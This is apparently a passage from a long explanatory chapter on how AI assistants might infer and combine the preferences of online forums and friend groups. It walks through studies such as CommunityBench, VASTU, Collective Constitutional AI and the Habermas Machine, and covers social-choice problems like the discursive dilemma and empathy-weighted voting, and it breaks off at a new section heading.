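DeepSeek-R1 was rated best at writing like a forum's members, but it picked their preferred comment only 31.5 percent of the time, the fourth-worst result of 17 models. An assistant could therefore sound just like a film photographer and still often fail to pick the comments that the forum's film photographers prefer. Three other language models, not the forums' members, judged the writing by comparing each reply with the profile.

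### How many people voted?

To know how much support each comment had, Lin and Wei needed its upvotes $U$ and downvotes $D$. Reddit publishes only the difference between them, the score $s$. A score of 5 could come from 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes or from 100 and 95. But Reddit does publish the share of upvotes, $r$, for the post that people were commenting on. If every comment has the same share as its post, the votes follow from the score:

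$$U = \frac{r\,s}{2r-1}, \qquad D = \frac{(1-r)\,s}{2r-1}$$

Lin and Wei then smooth the result, so that a comment with very few votes doesn't get an extreme estimate:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\alpha_0 + U}{\alpha_0 + \beta_0 + U + D}, \qquad \alpha_0 = r k_0, \quad \beta_0 = (1-r)k_0$$

In effect, this adds $k_0$ imaginary votes to each comment, split in the same proportions as the votes on the post. Each comment's share of the forum's support is its smoothed number of upvotes, $\alpha_0 + U$, divided by the total for all comments in the problem.

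Suppose 80 percent of the votes on a post about retouched scans are upvotes, and $k_0$ is 10. Each comment then gets 8 extra upvotes and 2 extra downvotes.

| Comment's score | Estimated upvotes | Estimated downvotes | Upvotes after smoothing | Share of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 10 | 48 | 48% |
| 12 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 24% |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 16% |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 12% |

Suppose the comment with a score of 12 really had 112 upvotes and 100 downvotes, making it both the most upvoted and the most disputed comment in the thread. The calculation would still give it 16 upvotes and 4 downvotes, because it applies the post's share of upvotes to every comment. After smoothing, the estimated share of upvotes, $\hat{r}$, is 0.8 for all four comments. The method was meant to distinguish a score of 5 with little disagreement from a score of 5 with a lot, but it can't do that with one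 ratio for the whole thread.

The 48 percent isn't a share of the members either, because someone can upvote all four comments or none. The figures are best read as a smoothed version of the comments' scores. We can use them to see which comment did best, but we can learn little from them about how divided the forum is.

### Recognising a forum without knowing what it likes

GPT-4o identified communities with 84.3 percent accuracy. When Lin and Wei repeated the task without the figures for how much support each comment had, GPT-4o kept 92 percent of that accuracy and was still right about 78 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 percent of its accuracy. GPT-4o's original score may therefore not be good evidence that it understands how forums' preferences differ.

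The words of the comments were mostly enough to identify the community. People discussing fixer and light meters are probably on a film photography forum, whichever comment got the most votes. The models may also have seen similar threads in training. Two other models depended more on the support figures. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 75 percent of its accuracy, and GLM-4-32B kept 70 percent. But Lin and Wei concluded that most of the models relied on surface clues.

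Models also did worse on forums with fewer subscribers. This is a problem for anyone who hopes an assistant will help small communities keep their own character, since it is most likely to misjudge those communities. Giving the models a forum's raw conversations instead of a summary improved their results, so an assistant may still be useful to a small forum with good archives.

### Scoring a reply by its neighbours

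In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) wanted to train models on a community's behaviour without asking anyone to rate replies. They reasoned that the replies a community accepts in similar situations tend to resemble each other, so a new reply that resembles them is more likely to be acceptable.

Their method first turns every post and reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. When someone on the film forum asks how to rescue a scratched negative, the method finds the 150 most similar earlier posts and collects the replies to them. It then scores a new reply by how close it is to those replies:

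$$p(x \mid h, c) \propto \frac{1}{|B(h)|}\sum_{j \in B(h)} K_\sigma(x, x_j), \qquad K_\sigma(x, x_j) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the new reply, $h$ is the post it answers, $c$ is the community, and $B(h)$ is the set of replies to similar posts. The kernel $K_\sigma$ is 1 when two replies are in the same place and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls.

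Suppose there are only three earlier replies and $\sigma$ is 1. A reply that recommends washing the negative again is at distances 1, 1 and 2 from them. Its kernel values are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.45. A reply that recommends removing the scratch with software is at distances 2, 2 and 3, and its kernel values average 0.09. The method treats the first reply as the one the forum prefers. A standard training procedure then uses many such pairs to make the model more likely to write replies like the preferred ones.

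Gerard and Volkova tested the score on pairs of comments from seven Reddit forums. Votes showed which comment in each pair had done better, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| Forum | Score based on similar posts | Score based on the whole forum | Model trained on people's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AskHistorians | 72% | 60% | 74% |
| AskHR | 71% | 68% | 75% |
| AskScienceFiction | 65% | 49% | 72% |
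| AskSocialScience | 64% | 59% | 80% |
| ChangeMyView | 61% | 57% | 68% |
| AskBaking | 60% | 53% | 65% |
| AskCulinary | 57% | 51% | 72% |

The method scored the comments without using votes, yet among historians it was nearly as accurate as a model trained on votes. It did much worse on cooking. In four of the seven forums, it was clearly more accurate when one comment had won by a larger margin.

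But the comparison replies included comments that lost as well as ones that won. The result therefore shows that typical comments tend to get more votes than unusual ones, but not that accepted and rejected comments occupy different regions, which is how Gerard and Volkova picture the method working. The test also used votes to determine the right answers, so it can't show whether the votes matched what members wanted.

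### Eating-disorder forums and Russian conflict reports

Gerard and Volkova then applied the method to communities where asking people to rate replies would be difficult or could do harm. These were groups for people with eating disorders on Reddit, Twitter and specialist forums, and Russian-language groups on the social network VKontakte that document a conflict. Judges compared the relevance and authenticity of replies from versions of the same model trained in different ways.

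The new method won 72 to 81 percent of comparisons with an ordinary model and 60 to 66 percent of comparisons with a model that had seen examples from the community. The most informative comparison was with a model trained only to imitate the community's text, which the new method beat 53.8 to 57.6 percent of the time. The lowest figure was for eating-disorder groups on Reddit, where the margin of error was 3.1 points, so the improvement was barely distinguishable from zero. (The paper's text gives this result as 58.8 percent, but its table gives 53.8.) Most of the benefit probably came from learning how members write, and only a little from the density score.

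The judges were three language models, which agreed with the majority of an expert panel in 78 percent of cases. The experts agreed only moderately with each other. We can't tell from this whether the groups' members would have welcomed the replies.

The method failed, for example, in a discussion of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug. Someone suggested that versions prepared by pharmacies weren't necessarily unsafe, and the real reply warned that nobody could guarantee their safety. Of two replies written by a model, the method gave the higher score to one that explained the keto diet. Neither of the model's replies was much like anything the community had accepted, so their ranking was mostly noise, but the training procedure would still have treated the diet advice as the community's preference.

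### Why prompting missed most of the valued comments

Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VASTU*, tested whether models could recognise comments that a forum's members had rewarded. They used 75,000 comments from 2016 and 2017, taken from 15 Reddit forums about games, science, politics, advice and general questions. Half the comments had scores in the top 5 percent for their forum, and the other half were below the 70th percentile. Leaving out the comments in between should have made the task easier.

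With simple prompts, language models missed more than 80 percent of the highly valued comments. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes to find out why. The model often treated short or obvious comments as lazy and swearing as unprofessional, and it dismissed gaming forums' in-jokes as irrelevant. On the film forum, it might reject "Sunny 16, mate" as low-effort, although that is the name of a rule for setting exposure without a meter and may be all the person needed. In expert forums, it sometimes approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

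The wording of the prompt may also have been partly responsible. The models had to say whether a comment was in the top 5 percent of its forum, but half the comments in the test were. A model that took the question literally would have good reason to answer no nearly every time. Prompts that made the models reason step by step, or consider a list of basic human values, reduced the misses by almost 30 percentage points. This suggests that at least some of the problem came from the threshold the models used for answering yes.

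Prompting still did worse than training. Models were scored on how well they separated valued comments from the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o scored 0.62 when its prompt also included the forum's description and the comment being answered. With the same information, a much smaller model trained on the votes scored 0.71. ModernBERT, a text classifier trained separately for each forum, scored highest, at 0.74.

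Goyal and colleagues conclude that models need training on each community's own data, but ModernBERT reached 0.73 when they trained it on all 15 forums together. The combined model had far more examples, which may have made up for mixing the forums. Even so, the tiny difference between combined and separate training suggests that much of what the model learned was what Reddit users reward in general. An assistant trained this way might have learned only a little about film photographers in particular.

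Forums valued different things, though. Friendly, supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in advice forums, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming forums. An assistant that learned to be warm from advice forums would annoy some people in gaming forums.

### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models in these studies were old by late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the density method's main tests used Pythia, a small model from 2023. The low scores are therefore a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

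*Handle with CARE* (Wen, Lim and Ma, 2026) tested two more recent models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, by having them comment on Covid news stories as members of 207 Reddit forums would. Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at matching each forum's general attitude, such as how negative its members tended to be, when it was told which forum it was writing for.

It improved much less at predicting how a forum reacted to a particular story. It got the attitude right for 59 percent of stories without the forum's name and 63 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 63 to 62 percent. The name also helped Gemini 3.1 Pro match the tone of 95 forums but made it worse at matching 75 others. A model can correctly describe film photographers as prone to complaining and still fail to predict whether they will complain about a particular story.

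The study treated up to five of the highest-scoring comments under each story as the forum's reaction. The top comment alone matched the overall attitude only 68 percent of the time. So the models weren't much less accurate than that comment, and an assistant that quoted it as "what the community thinks" would often be wrong too.

Newer models still seem to have trouble when they can't rely on what they learned in training. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) invented norms for a community of AI agents, so no model could have read about them before. Agents had to follow the norms to take part in a debate. Without extra help, they failed to learn the norms, even though doing so would have made their answers more accurate. Adding a component for working out norms sometimes helped, but the results depended heavily on the kind of norm and the model. This fits the leakage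 test in CommunityBench. If the film forum adopts an unusual rule next month, an assistant that knows a lot about film photographers may not notice.

Better models may well solve these problems, but a perfect score on CommunityBench or VASTU would only show that a model predicts votes perfectly.

### What is an upvote worth?

Votes have a big advantage over comments because they include the opinions of members who never comment. In *Why do people participate in small online communities?*, many of the Reddit users who called themselves lurkers said they actively voted on posts. On the film forum, where perhaps a few hundred of the 60,000 members post, votes may be the broadest evidence available without a poll.

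The same interviews show that an upvote needn't mean "I prefer this". Participants saw voting as a way to support the person who had posted. One upvoted posts and comments because he wanted his small fibre-arts forum to survive. If the film forum's members upvote every beginner's first blurry print, they are probably being kind to the beginners and may not want to see more blurry prints.

*Consumers and Curators* (2017), which recorded people's behaviour on Reddit, found that nearly a third of voters rarely opened a post or its comments before voting on the post. A post called "Why I've started retouching my scans" could therefore collect downvotes from people who never saw the pictures. This is less of a worry for votes on comments, since people usually have to open the thread to see them.

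A comment's score also depends on when it was posted. According to *KARMA* (2026), earlier research on a single Reddit forum found that the time of a comment and its writer's history strongly influenced its popularity. KARMA's own model, which used only the text and its context, sorted comments into two classes by score with 71 percent accuracy, so the words explain only part of the score. Suppose the comment against retouching appeared ten minutes after the post and 900 people saw it, while the defence appeared nine hours later, when only four people were still reading. Forty upvotes from 900 readers is about 4 percent, while three from four readers is 75 percent. A model given only the scores would rank the comment against retouching higher, even though a much larger share of readers upvoted the defence.

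### When an AI adds another ranking

Reddit Answers is Reddit's AI system for turning users' comments into answers. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) sent it 10,000 questions three times each and compared the comments it used with the others in the same threads.

The typical comment the AI used had a higher score than 91 percent of the comments in its thread, compared with 45 percent for the typical comment it didn't use. The typical used comment also appeared earlier, 1.2 hours after the post rather than 5.9. Comments with a score of zero or less made up 5.1 percent of all comments but only 0.5 percent of those in the answers. People who disagree with a forum's majority can therefore be left out before the AI starts writing.

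The system also dropped most of the first-person language people used. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3 percent of the words in the quoted comments but only 0.06 percent of those in the answers. "I ruined two rolls this way" becomes advice about how to develop film, and the reader can no longer tell that it is based on one person's experience with two rolls.

Another problem was that when a question came from one of the smaller forums in the study, about two thirds of the posts the system found came from larger ones. A question from the film forum could easily get an answer from a general photography forum whose members mostly use digital cameras. If readers upvote the comments they find through such answers, the most popular comments will become even more popular, though the audit didn't test this.

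### What the surviving posts leave out

Moderators decide which posts survive. If two purists on the film forum's moderation team delete every defence of retouching, a model trained on the remaining posts will see no examples of anyone defending it. With the density method, any new defence would get a low score because it resembles nothing in the archive. The assistant would learn to avoid the subject, and members who like retouching would have even more reason to think they were alone.

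VASTU excluded removed comments, so it tested which permitted comments members value, not which comments they consider unacceptable. Its lower group may also contain many comments that nobody minded, because a comment can have a low score either because people disliked it or because few scrolled far enough to see it.

Gerard and Volkova write that acceptance "should not be treated as normative endorsement or consent", and that it reflects the people most able or willing to take part. Silent readers don't reply, and members who left because they hated the norms no longer post. A coordinated group could also change what the model learns by flooding a forum with likes. The researchers advise against using the method on small, polarised or fast-changing communities without human supervision, or on communities with harmful norms. The last warning is especially important for eating-disorder groups,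 where a reply can be typical and still encourage someone to starve.

Even an honest, well-informed member may be voting on a different question from the one the assistant is trying to answer. A film photographer can enjoy a retouched scan but downvote it because it doesn't belong on the forum. Such votes are better evidence of an injunctive norm than of private preferences. They would help an assistant that advises newcomers on what to post, but could mislead one that recommends pictures.

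### Can Reddit tell us anything about groups of friends?

Lin and Wei based CommunityBench on the theory of common identity and common bonds, so they claim it covers both kinds of group. For identity, GPT-4o summarised the values in each forum's 50 most upvoted posts. For bonds, it described the style, interactions and range of opinions in 20 top comments from a thread.

The first is a reasonable way to find out what a forum's members say it stands for, although it leaves out unpopular views. The second doesn't measure bonds, because a thread can be warm, funny and full of replies even if its writers never meet again. Lin and Wei also link relational bonds to the community identification task, but a model doing that task is given only comments, their support and some forum profiles, which don't show whether any two of the writers have spoken before. Checking whether the same people keep answering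 each other would be much closer to the theory.

Bonds between members may be rare anyway, since the interviews with members of small Reddit forums found only one forum that was a group of friends. CommunityBench may include some forums like that one, but it doesn't label them, so its results can't show whether models understand friends better or worse than strangers. Its scores are best treated as evidence about groups of strangers, including identity groups.

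Votes would also mean something different among friends. When Maya puts a thumbs-up under "Let's camp", the other four know it was her, and they may care more about her reaction than about anyone else's. A joke about being broke can be fine from the friend who can't afford the cottage but hurtful from one of the others. A method that scores only the words and their context would give both jokes the same score.

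The friends also don't produce enough data. The density method compares each new situation with 150 similar ones, but they plan only one big trip a year. An assistant could use fewer comparisons or borrow conversations from other groups of friends, but the borrowed conversations wouldn't show that nobody in this group plans anything before noon.

Suppose the assistant used the method on the friends' chat anyway. Over the years, the friends have answered most suggestions with something like "I'm happy with anything", and nobody has ever objected. That reply would score higher than "I hate tents", so the assistant would learn to give it too.

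## How should a group be asked, and how should its answers be combined?

Even if every member answers honestly, what a group seems to want can depend on whom the assistant asks, how it words the question and how it combines the answers. The film forum is hard to ask because it has 60,000 members and most rarely post. The five friends are easy to ask, but their answers are harder to combine because each friend cares what the others want.

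### Whose answers count on a forum?

A *sampling frame* is the list from which a pollster picks people to ask, and the forum has several possible ones. Suppose 9,000 of its 60,000 registered members visited last month and 400 of those posted something. If the assistant picks 600 people at random from the full list, about 90 of them will be recent visitors and about four will have posted. If it picks only from the 400, it will hear from the members who supply the forum's content but leave out the 8,600 who visited without posting.

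If 600 randomly chosen members all answered, the result would usually be within about 4 percentage points of what all 60,000 would say. The 2,000 people who voted in the forum's poll on retouched scans decided for themselves whether to take part, so their result could be further off even though there were more of them. Many of the 600 wouldn't answer, just as most people who received the MovieLens survey didn't.

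Statistics can't determine who counts as a member. Someone who registered in 2014 to ask one question about a broken shutter is still on the forum's full list. Tajfel and Turner defined a group as people who see themselves as its members, so the assistant could start by asking, "Do you think of yourself as part of this forum?" The question is an inference from their theory.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had to define a much larger public, the American adults who would write principles for an AI chatbot. They recruited 1,002 people who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but they couldn't match it by race because the survey company's tools didn't allow it. They also excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, since a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter wouldn't bias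 the sample much because 58 percent of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT or used it, but that leaves up to 42 percent who hadn't.

A filter like this could do more damage on the film forum. If the assistant asked about retouched scans but excluded anyone who had never scanned a negative, the remaining members would know the subject, but the answers would leave out the views of the darkroom purists.

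When people know each other, using their social network to choose whom to ask may work better than random selection. *New Models and Methods for Formation and Analysis of Social Networks* (2017) collected data on people's preferences and friendships through a Facebook app and concluded that this approach was more reliable than random polling. It might suit a circle of several hundred friends and acquaintances, but with only five friends, the assistant can ask everyone.

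### What should the question say?

"Would you enjoy seeing retouched scans here?" is about a private preference, while "Should members post retouched scans here?" is about an injunctive norm. An assistant that asks only one of these questions shouldn't report the result as an answer to the other.

A question can also remind people of their identity. "Should we stay a film forum or allow digital retouching?" brings digital photographers to mind, and the research on prototypes suggests that this could make answers stricter. Nobody has tested that question, but pollsters have long known that wording can affect results.

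The assistant can also change the meaning of people's answers by rewording them. Huang and colleagues asked for general statements about how an AI should behave, then reworded them as instructions for training. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Ordinary politeness could satisfy the original statement, but the instruction requires choosing the more respectful of two responses even when both are polite. The researchers tried to change as little as possible, but acknowledged that rewording could make the principles less faithful to what the public wanted.

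### A poll or a discussion?

A poll collects the opinions people already have. In *deliberation*, members hear each other's reasons before they decide. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of including everyone, giving them an equal say and having them think the issue through at the same time.

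A vote open to all the film photographers would count them equally, but many would vote without much thought. An open thread would allow discussion, but the people with the most time would write most of it. A panel of 30 randomly chosen members could discuss the question carefully and on equal terms, but it would leave out the other 59,970.

A poll is probably enough to find out what people enjoy, and holding it before any discussion avoids some of the group's influence. Deliberation seems more useful for setting a rule, because members have to live with each other's reasons as well as the result. It could also reveal that many people like retouched scans and had assumed they were alone, if someone is willing to say so first.

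### Voting on each other's statements

Huang and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of a poll and a discussion. They used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements to show people what a useful one looked like. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation, and cast 38,252 votes.

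Polis sorts people into opinion groups according to how similarly they vote. It then scores each statement by its *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g \in G} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The formula estimates the chance that a random member of each opinion group $g$ agrees with statement $s$, then multiplies these chances together. A statement that one group overwhelmingly rejects gets a low score even if that group is small.

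Suppose Polis found two opinion groups on the film forum, with purists making up 20 percent of voters.

| Statement | Purists who agree | Other members who agree | All voters who agree | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow retouched scans everywhere | 10% | 90% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Allow them in a separate section | 65% | 75% | 73% | 0.49 |

The two statements are almost equally popular, but the second scores more than five times as high. The purists have as much weight as everyone else combined. This weighting protects a minority that votes as a bloc, but it makes the result depend on how the program groups people. If 85 percent of every group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.72 with two groups and 0.61 with three.

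Huang and colleagues found two opinion groups and kept statements that scored at least about 0.72. They chose this cut-off to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in the principles Anthropic already used for its Claude models. They then trained one model on each set of principles. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. However, they didn't directly measure whether that model followed its principles, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between them.

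*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring formula partly answers this objection, because a majority can't simply outvote a group that Polis recognises. But the 15 percent of each group who disagree with a statement still lose. Even if all of them are, say, members who can't see colours well, they won't be counted as a separate group unless they also vote alike on other statements.

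### Writing a statement that most people can accept

The Habermas Machine, which researchers mostly at Google DeepMind described in 2024, is designed to turn people's opinions, written in their own words, into a statement that the whole group can endorse. If five members of the film forum used it, each would write a short paragraph on retouched scans. One language model would generate perhaps 32 candidate statements, and a second would predict how each of the five members would rank them. A voting rule would combine these predicted rankings, and the group would see the winner or a few of the top candidates.

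Up to this point, the election is only simulated. In the experiments, participants then ranked the statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winning one. The machine revised that statement, and the participants voted again. One question took about 15 minutes. Tessler and colleagues report that the statements' high endorsement came more from the simulated election than from the writing.

The machine combines rankings because people can gain influence by exaggerating their ratings. If the assistant added up scores out of ten, a purist who mildly disliked a statement could give it 0 and cancel out several people who quite liked it, whereas in a ranking the purist could only put it last.

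People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators more than 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones gave minorities extra weight. Whether that is a fault depends on the forum's standard of fairness. The researchers replicated their findings with a representative sample of people in the UK.

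Critics in 2025 questioned the machine's goal rather than its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas, the philosopher the machine is named after, didn't think discussion should be designed to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that choosing what to optimise already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. The forum's members might all endorse "Members may post retouched scans if they respect the spirit of film photography," because the purists and their opponents interpret it differently. The moderators would still have to decide whether a particular picture respected that spirit.

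The machine also doesn't inform anyone. According to *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), it only looks for common ground among people who already know about the subject. If members wrongly believe that every scan needs heavy retouching, their agreed statement could contain the same mistake.

Members' time is a further limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on members' behalf, which raises the separate question of when an AI may speak for someone.

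### When majorities contradict each other

Asking more than one question creates a problem that better wording can't solve. Suppose the forum requires moderators to remove a picture if it is heavily retouched and the member presented it as untouched. Three moderators review a suspicious picture of a lighthouse.

| Moderator | Is it heavily retouched? | Did the member present it as untouched? | Remove it? |
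|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Yes | No | No |
| Tom | No | Yes | No |
| Lena | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | **No** |

Each moderator has applied the rule correctly. Yet most moderators think the first condition holds, most think the second holds, and most think the picture should stay. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. It first came up in research on courts, where three judges, taking a majority vote on each question, can find that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it, but that the defendant isn't liable.

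With three conditions, each condition can have majority support even though everyone rejects the proposal. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. Two think the danger is serious, two think the device would work, and two think they can bear the loss. But each worker rejects a different condition, so all three vote against the device.

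List and Pettit proved that no procedure that meets some fairly modest conditions, which majority voting also meets, can always turn consistent individual judgments into a consistent set for the group. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the problem can be avoided when, roughly, people can be lined up so that on every question those who say yes are all at one end. Priya, Tom and Lena can't be lined up this way, because Lena has to stand in the middle but is the only one who says yes to the last question.

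The forum can go by the votes on the conditions, which would remove the picture, or by the votes on the outcome, which would keep it. Voting on the conditions gives the member a reason for the decision and makes it easier to treat the next picture the same way. Voting on the outcome avoids removing a picture that two of the three moderators want to keep. The forum should choose the method before the votes are in, because afterwards anyone can pick the one that gives the result they like.

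An assistant that summarises old polls can run into the same problem. Suppose the forum voted against advertising in January, to pay for more picture storage in March, and against a membership fee in June. Each result may be accurate, but together they describe a community that wants storage it can't pay for.

The dilemma doesn't depend on what holds a group together, so the five friends could face it too. It probably matters more to identity groups, because List and Pettit expect groups with a purpose to want common principles behind their decisions. The friends are more likely to go to the pub without agreeing on a principle.

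### When friends care about each other's happiness

Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Cy, are choosing between options X and Y. Each rates how much they would enjoy each option, leaving the others' feelings aside. Ana and Ben both rate X at 8 and Y at 5, while Cy rates X at 3 and Y at 7. If the ratings are simply added, X wins by 19 to 17.

But Ana and Ben may not enjoy X much if Cy is miserable. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier (2014), in *Empathetic Social Choice on Social Networks*, include this concern in each person's utility, the number that represents how good an option is for them:

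$$u_j(a) = \sum_k w_{jk}\,u^I_k(a)$$

Here $u^I_k(a)$ is person $k$'s own enjoyment of option $a$, and $w_{jk}$ is how much person $j$ cares about that enjoyment. Each person's weights, including the one on their own enjoyment, add up to 1. The formula looks like DeGroot's averaging, but nobody changes their opinion about the options.

If Ana and Ben each give half their weight to Cy, and Cy thinks only about himself, Ana's utility for X is half of 8 plus half of 3, or 5.5.

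| Option | Ana | Ben | Cy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, own enjoyment only | 8 | 8 | 3 | **19** |
| Y, own enjoyment only | 5 | 5 | 7 | 17 |
| X, with concern for Cy | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 14 |
| Y, with concern for Cy | 6 | 6 | 7 | **19** |

Y now wins by 19 to 14. Counting Ana's and Ben's enjoyment at half weight and Cy's at double gives the same totals. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier describe this as each person implicitly delegating part of their vote to the people they care about. Awkwardly, this means that Cy counts four times as much as Ana because she is generous and he isn't, and that a friend nobody else cared about would never count for more than one vote.

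In a second version of the model, people care about each other's overall happiness, which depends partly on how happy their friends are. If Cy also gave half his weight to Ana, Y would win by 18 to 16.5 in the first version but only by about 17.7 to 17.3 in the second. Cy would be happier with X because Ana enjoys it, and in the second version Ana and Ben would take that into account.

### Don't count Cy twice

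The assistant has to know whether the friends' answers already take one another's feelings into account. If it asks, "What do you want, all things considered?", Ana compares 6 for Y with 5.5 for X and says Y. Ben does the same, and Cy wanted Y all along, so all three agree and the assistant has nothing left to adjust. If it then applied the weights to these answers, Y would win by 20 to 11.5, and Cy's feelings would be counted twice, once when Ana and Ben answered and again when the assistant weighted their answers.

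The winner would be the same this time, but double counting can change the result. Suppose Y is fully booked and the alternative to X is Z, worth 3 to Ana, 3 to Ben and 5 to Cy. With concern for Cy included once, X wins by 14 to 13. If the assistant includes that concern again, Z wins by 14 to 11.5. It would then send all three to Z for Cy's sake, even though Ana and Ben had already considered him and still preferred X.

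Salehi-Abari and Boutilier note that people's stated preferences may already reflect some consideration for their friends, so adding weights could count it twice. They avoid this by asking people only about their own enjoyment and the weights. The assistant could therefore ask, "How much would you enjoy each option if the others were equally happy with both?" and add the weights afterwards. Or it could ask, "Which should the group choose?" and leave the weights out.

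The second question is more natural, but people can only allow for what they think their friends want. If all five friends wrongly believe that Maya loves camping, they'll all vote for a campsite for her sake. It might help to ask the first question, show everyone the results, and then ask the second. This is an inference, and with only five people it would be hard to keep the ratings anonymous.

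The weights are also hard to estimate. Few people could say whether their weight for Cy should be 0.3 or 0.5, and fewer would want Cy to see the number. Salehi-Abari and Boutilier suggest estimating the weights from a social network, and *Empathic network learning for multi-expert emergency decision-making under incomplete and inconsistent information* (2025) infers them for experts making emergency decisions. But an assistant that counted messages might give Ana's highest weight to the friend who organises the shopping, even if she cares more about someone else. The model also doesn't allow negative weights, so it can't represent siblings who enjoy a film less because the other one chose it.

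In simulations with 1,000 people and five options, ignoring concern for others changed the group's choice 58 percent of the time when each person gave others a high share of their weight, three quarters. When that share was only a quarter, ignoring it still changed the choice in 29 percent of runs, using the second version of the model. These figures show how much concern for others would matter at these levels, but not whether real people have that much concern.

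### The average, the least happy or the happiest?

Researchers have developed many rules for combining ratings in group recommenders, which suggest films or restaurants to several people at once. In *Group modeling*, Masthoff compares ten strategies for choosing television programmes. Four of them split evenly over Ana, Ben and Cy's original ratings.

| Rule | Score for X (8, 8, 3) | Score for Y (5, 5, 7) | Choice |
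|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.3 | 5.7 | X |
| Least misery: use the lowest rating | 3 | 5 | Y |
| Average without misery: drop anything rated below 4 | Dropped | 5.7 | Y |
| Most pleasure: use the highest rating | 8 | 7 | X |

Averaging can leave the same person disappointed every time. Under least misery, any one member's dislike can rule out something that all the others love.

In Masthoff's first experiment, 39 students chose video clips for three imaginary viewers. Their choices mostly followed the average, least misery or average without misery, and no rule clearly dominated. Ten students sometimes chose a clip even though another was at least as good for every viewer and better for some. For example, eight put a clip rated 6, 6 and 5 ahead of one rated 6, 9 and 7. Two of these students said they considered how unequal the ratings were. An assistant that only tried to raise people's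 scores would miss this wish for equality.

Some of the students learned that two of the viewers were watching with their grandfather. This made no significant difference, although Masthoff had expected these students to favour him. One student said the grandfather's scores had been partly ignored because of his age. The experiment provides no evidence that people apply different rules to families, but it was a weak test, since the viewers were only names on paper.

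### Choosing a rule by how close people are

Gartrell, Xing and colleagues (2010) studied real relationships in *Enhancing Group Recommendation by Incorporating Social Relationship Interactions*. They recruited 32 students in ten groups: four couples, two groups of three close friends, three pairs of acquaintances and one group of 12 people who had barely met. Everyone watched trailers for 20 films and rated them alone. Each group then discussed the films and agreed on a joint rating for each.

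The researchers picked one couple, one pair of acquaintances and the group of 12, and checked which rule best matched their joint ratings. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Rule | Couple | Acquaintances | 12 near-strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most pleasure | **0.83** | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.74 | **0.93** | 0.59 |
| Least misery | 0.49 | 0.87 | **0.95** |

The couple's joint ratings were closest to those of the partner who liked the film more, while the near-strangers' ratings followed those of the member who liked it least, perhaps out of politeness. Gartrell and colleagues concluded that the best rule for combining ratings depends on how close the group's members are to each other.

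One group of each kind is thin evidence for that conclusion. The group of near-strangers was also a different size from the others, and 12 people are more likely than two to include someone who hates a film. Knowledge of the films mattered too. In one pair, the joint ratings correlated at 0.94 with those of the person who had seen 17 of the 20 films, but at only 0.13 with those of the person who had seen seven. A formula that used closeness, knowledge and disagreement predicted the ten groups' ratings with about a third less error than an earlier method, but the researchers had chosen some of its settings after looking at the same data.

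The study describes what groups did, and an assistant that copies them may not make a good recommendation. If Ana, Ben and Cy are close friends, Gartrell and colleagues' rule would choose X, because 8 is the highest rating, while Salehi-Abari and Boutilier's model would choose Y, because Ana and Ben care about Cy. Both start from the idea that close friends don't just average their ratings, but they differ on what to do instead. A couple may follow the happier partner because the other one enjoys seeing them happy or because the other one has given up arguing, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

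Whether a group recommender is useful at all may also depend on the members' relationships. *Can Automated Group Recommender Systems Help Consumers Make Better Choices?* reports two experiments in which one person chose for a group. When that person was free to ignore the recommendation, whether the recommender led to better choices for the group depended on the quality of the group's relationships.

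None of this research shows which rule suits an identity group. Twelve people who have just met have weak ties, but they don't necessarily share a cause. Film photographers might accept an outcome they dislike because it's good for the forum, and none of the four rules accounts for that.

### What language models do when nobody names a rule

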